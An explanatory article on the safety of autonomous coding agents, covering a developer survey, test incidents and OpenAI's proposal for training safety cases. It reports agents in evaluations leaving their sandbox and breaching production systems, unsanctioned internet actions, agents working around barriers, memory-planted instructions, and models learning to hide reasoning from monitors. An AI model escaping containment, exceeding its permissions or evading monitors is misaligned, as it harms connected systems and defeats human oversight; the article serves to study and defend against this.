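
Agents' longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed about the same. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people gradually trust an agent more as they get used to it. Agents can therefore take more unsupervised actions even when the model hasn't changed.

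Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that they matched greater autonomy for agents with stronger safeguards. The researchers compared the autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy went with more approval without close review. Autonomy was not significantly associated with the use of a safeguard in any of 110 comparisons, and only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

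The survey suggests that a company should not expect its developers to add controls unprompted as they hand over more work, though it cannot show that autonomy causes carelessness. The developers wanted controls that do not depend on constant attention. In more than half of their answers about what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, they asked for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

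### Two warnings from tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute separately found 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

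Both tests used reduced safeguards, and neither resembles ordinary coding. They show what capable agents may do with few restrictions, but a developer cannot use them to estimate the risk of everyday work with Claude Code or Codex. The institute's figure is also imprecise. Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 4% to 14%. The 19 actions were clustered in ten runs, whereas a random distribution would have spread them across about 18. Perhaps some tasks made overstepping more likely, or an agent that had overstepped once was likely to do it again.

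The July incident is evidence against relying on any single protection. The agents tried to go where they should not and succeeded, so both their training and their containment had failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. The company now depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. As a model gains wider access in real use, its own good behaviour and the product's controls both become more important, because a sandbox does not protect the systems a user has connected.

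Monitoring has become a large part of OpenAI's response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through its expanded system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what had happened before it ran the test, so the result is better evidence that the system would catch a repeat than that it would catch something new. The system faced a real case in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. It flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

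Eighteen minutes is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day, but too slow to prevent a quick deletion. The monitoring is also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says that tighter security has delayed research. If better models misbehave a tenth as often, each problem the monitor catches will cost ten times as much to find. That will tempt companies to cut monitoring, even though one undetected intrusion could cost them far more than they saved.

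### What makes an agent different from other components

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, distinguishes the reliability of a component, which means that it does what its specification says, from the safety of a system, which means that its parts, users and surroundings do not combine to cause harm. Either can exist without the other. For example, MCAS met its requirements but contributed to two crashes, while the Therac-20's software was faulty but injured nobody.

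Coding agents can show the same difference. In Anthropic's February exercise, Claude leaked the credentials almost every time because it was highly reliable at doing what its user asked.

Agents also break three assumptions behind most safety standards. The first is that a component does not work against its own barriers. The program in an infusion pump cannot search for a way around the circuit that limits the motor, but a coding agent has general tools and may try to get around a barrier that blocks its task. Engineers usually estimate how often a component attempts a harmful action separately from how often the barriers fail to stop it, but with an agent the two are linked. If a new model attempts a tenth as many harmful actions but each attempt is five times as likely to get past the barriers, the number that succeed falls only by half.

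A flaw in a sandbox can be harmless for years, then become dangerous when a new model can find it. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems so that it finds such flaws first. As another precaution, Anthropic originally designed Claude Cowork so that no component had the authority to grant the agent an exception, though it has since changed that design.

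The second assumption is that a component stays the same between approvals. A coding agent changes whenever its developer updates the model, and the services it uses may change too. Anthropic points out that a team can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, while a tool hosted elsewhere can change its behaviour after the team has approved it. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, advises in a column for SC Media that teams repeat their tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. He sells security for agents, but the advice follows from how often these parts change.

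The third assumption is that nobody is trying to make the component fail. Attackers do try to make coding agents fail, and improvements to the product can give them more ways to do it. Agents increasingly keep notes and other material from one session to the next, and Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in this memory will load again each time the agent starts. Agents that divide work among themselves can also be attacked if one trusts another's report more than it would trust the web page the report is based on.

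### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case covers the whole system. A high test score can be part of the argument but cannot replace it, because the score does not describe the deployment context.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The proposal combines both of the approaches this debate tends to set against each other. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three technical parts:

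- Alignment training is meant to reduce the model's tendency to misbehave. Developers would repair tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- Containment covers the sandboxes and the research systems that host them. Developers would attack these repeatedly with versions of the model still in training, and keep records of its activity that nobody can alter.
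- Monitoring would look for misbehaviour as it happens, alert a person on call, and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

The three defences protect against each other's failures, but they are not independent. The monitor relies partly on the model's step-by-step reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model could learn to leave out the signs the monitor needs, and one mistake in training would weaken two of the three defences. OpenAI therefore recommends withholding the reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards.

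The people who want a training run to continue are also the ones best placed to write its safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants to counter this conflict of interest. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

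OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, so a safety case for training Claude Opus 4.6 would not have covered PocketOS's account-wide token.

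Companies that use agents have to make that part of the argument themselves. Karliner suggests that before they give an agent more autonomy, they should require evidence that it stays within its permissions when someone tries to make it exceed them, that the controls detect and stop any such attempt, and that staff can shut the agent down and cancel its credentials. For security work, OpenAI advises starting agents on read-only tasks, then allowing limited automated actions, and keeping people responsible for high-impact decisions.
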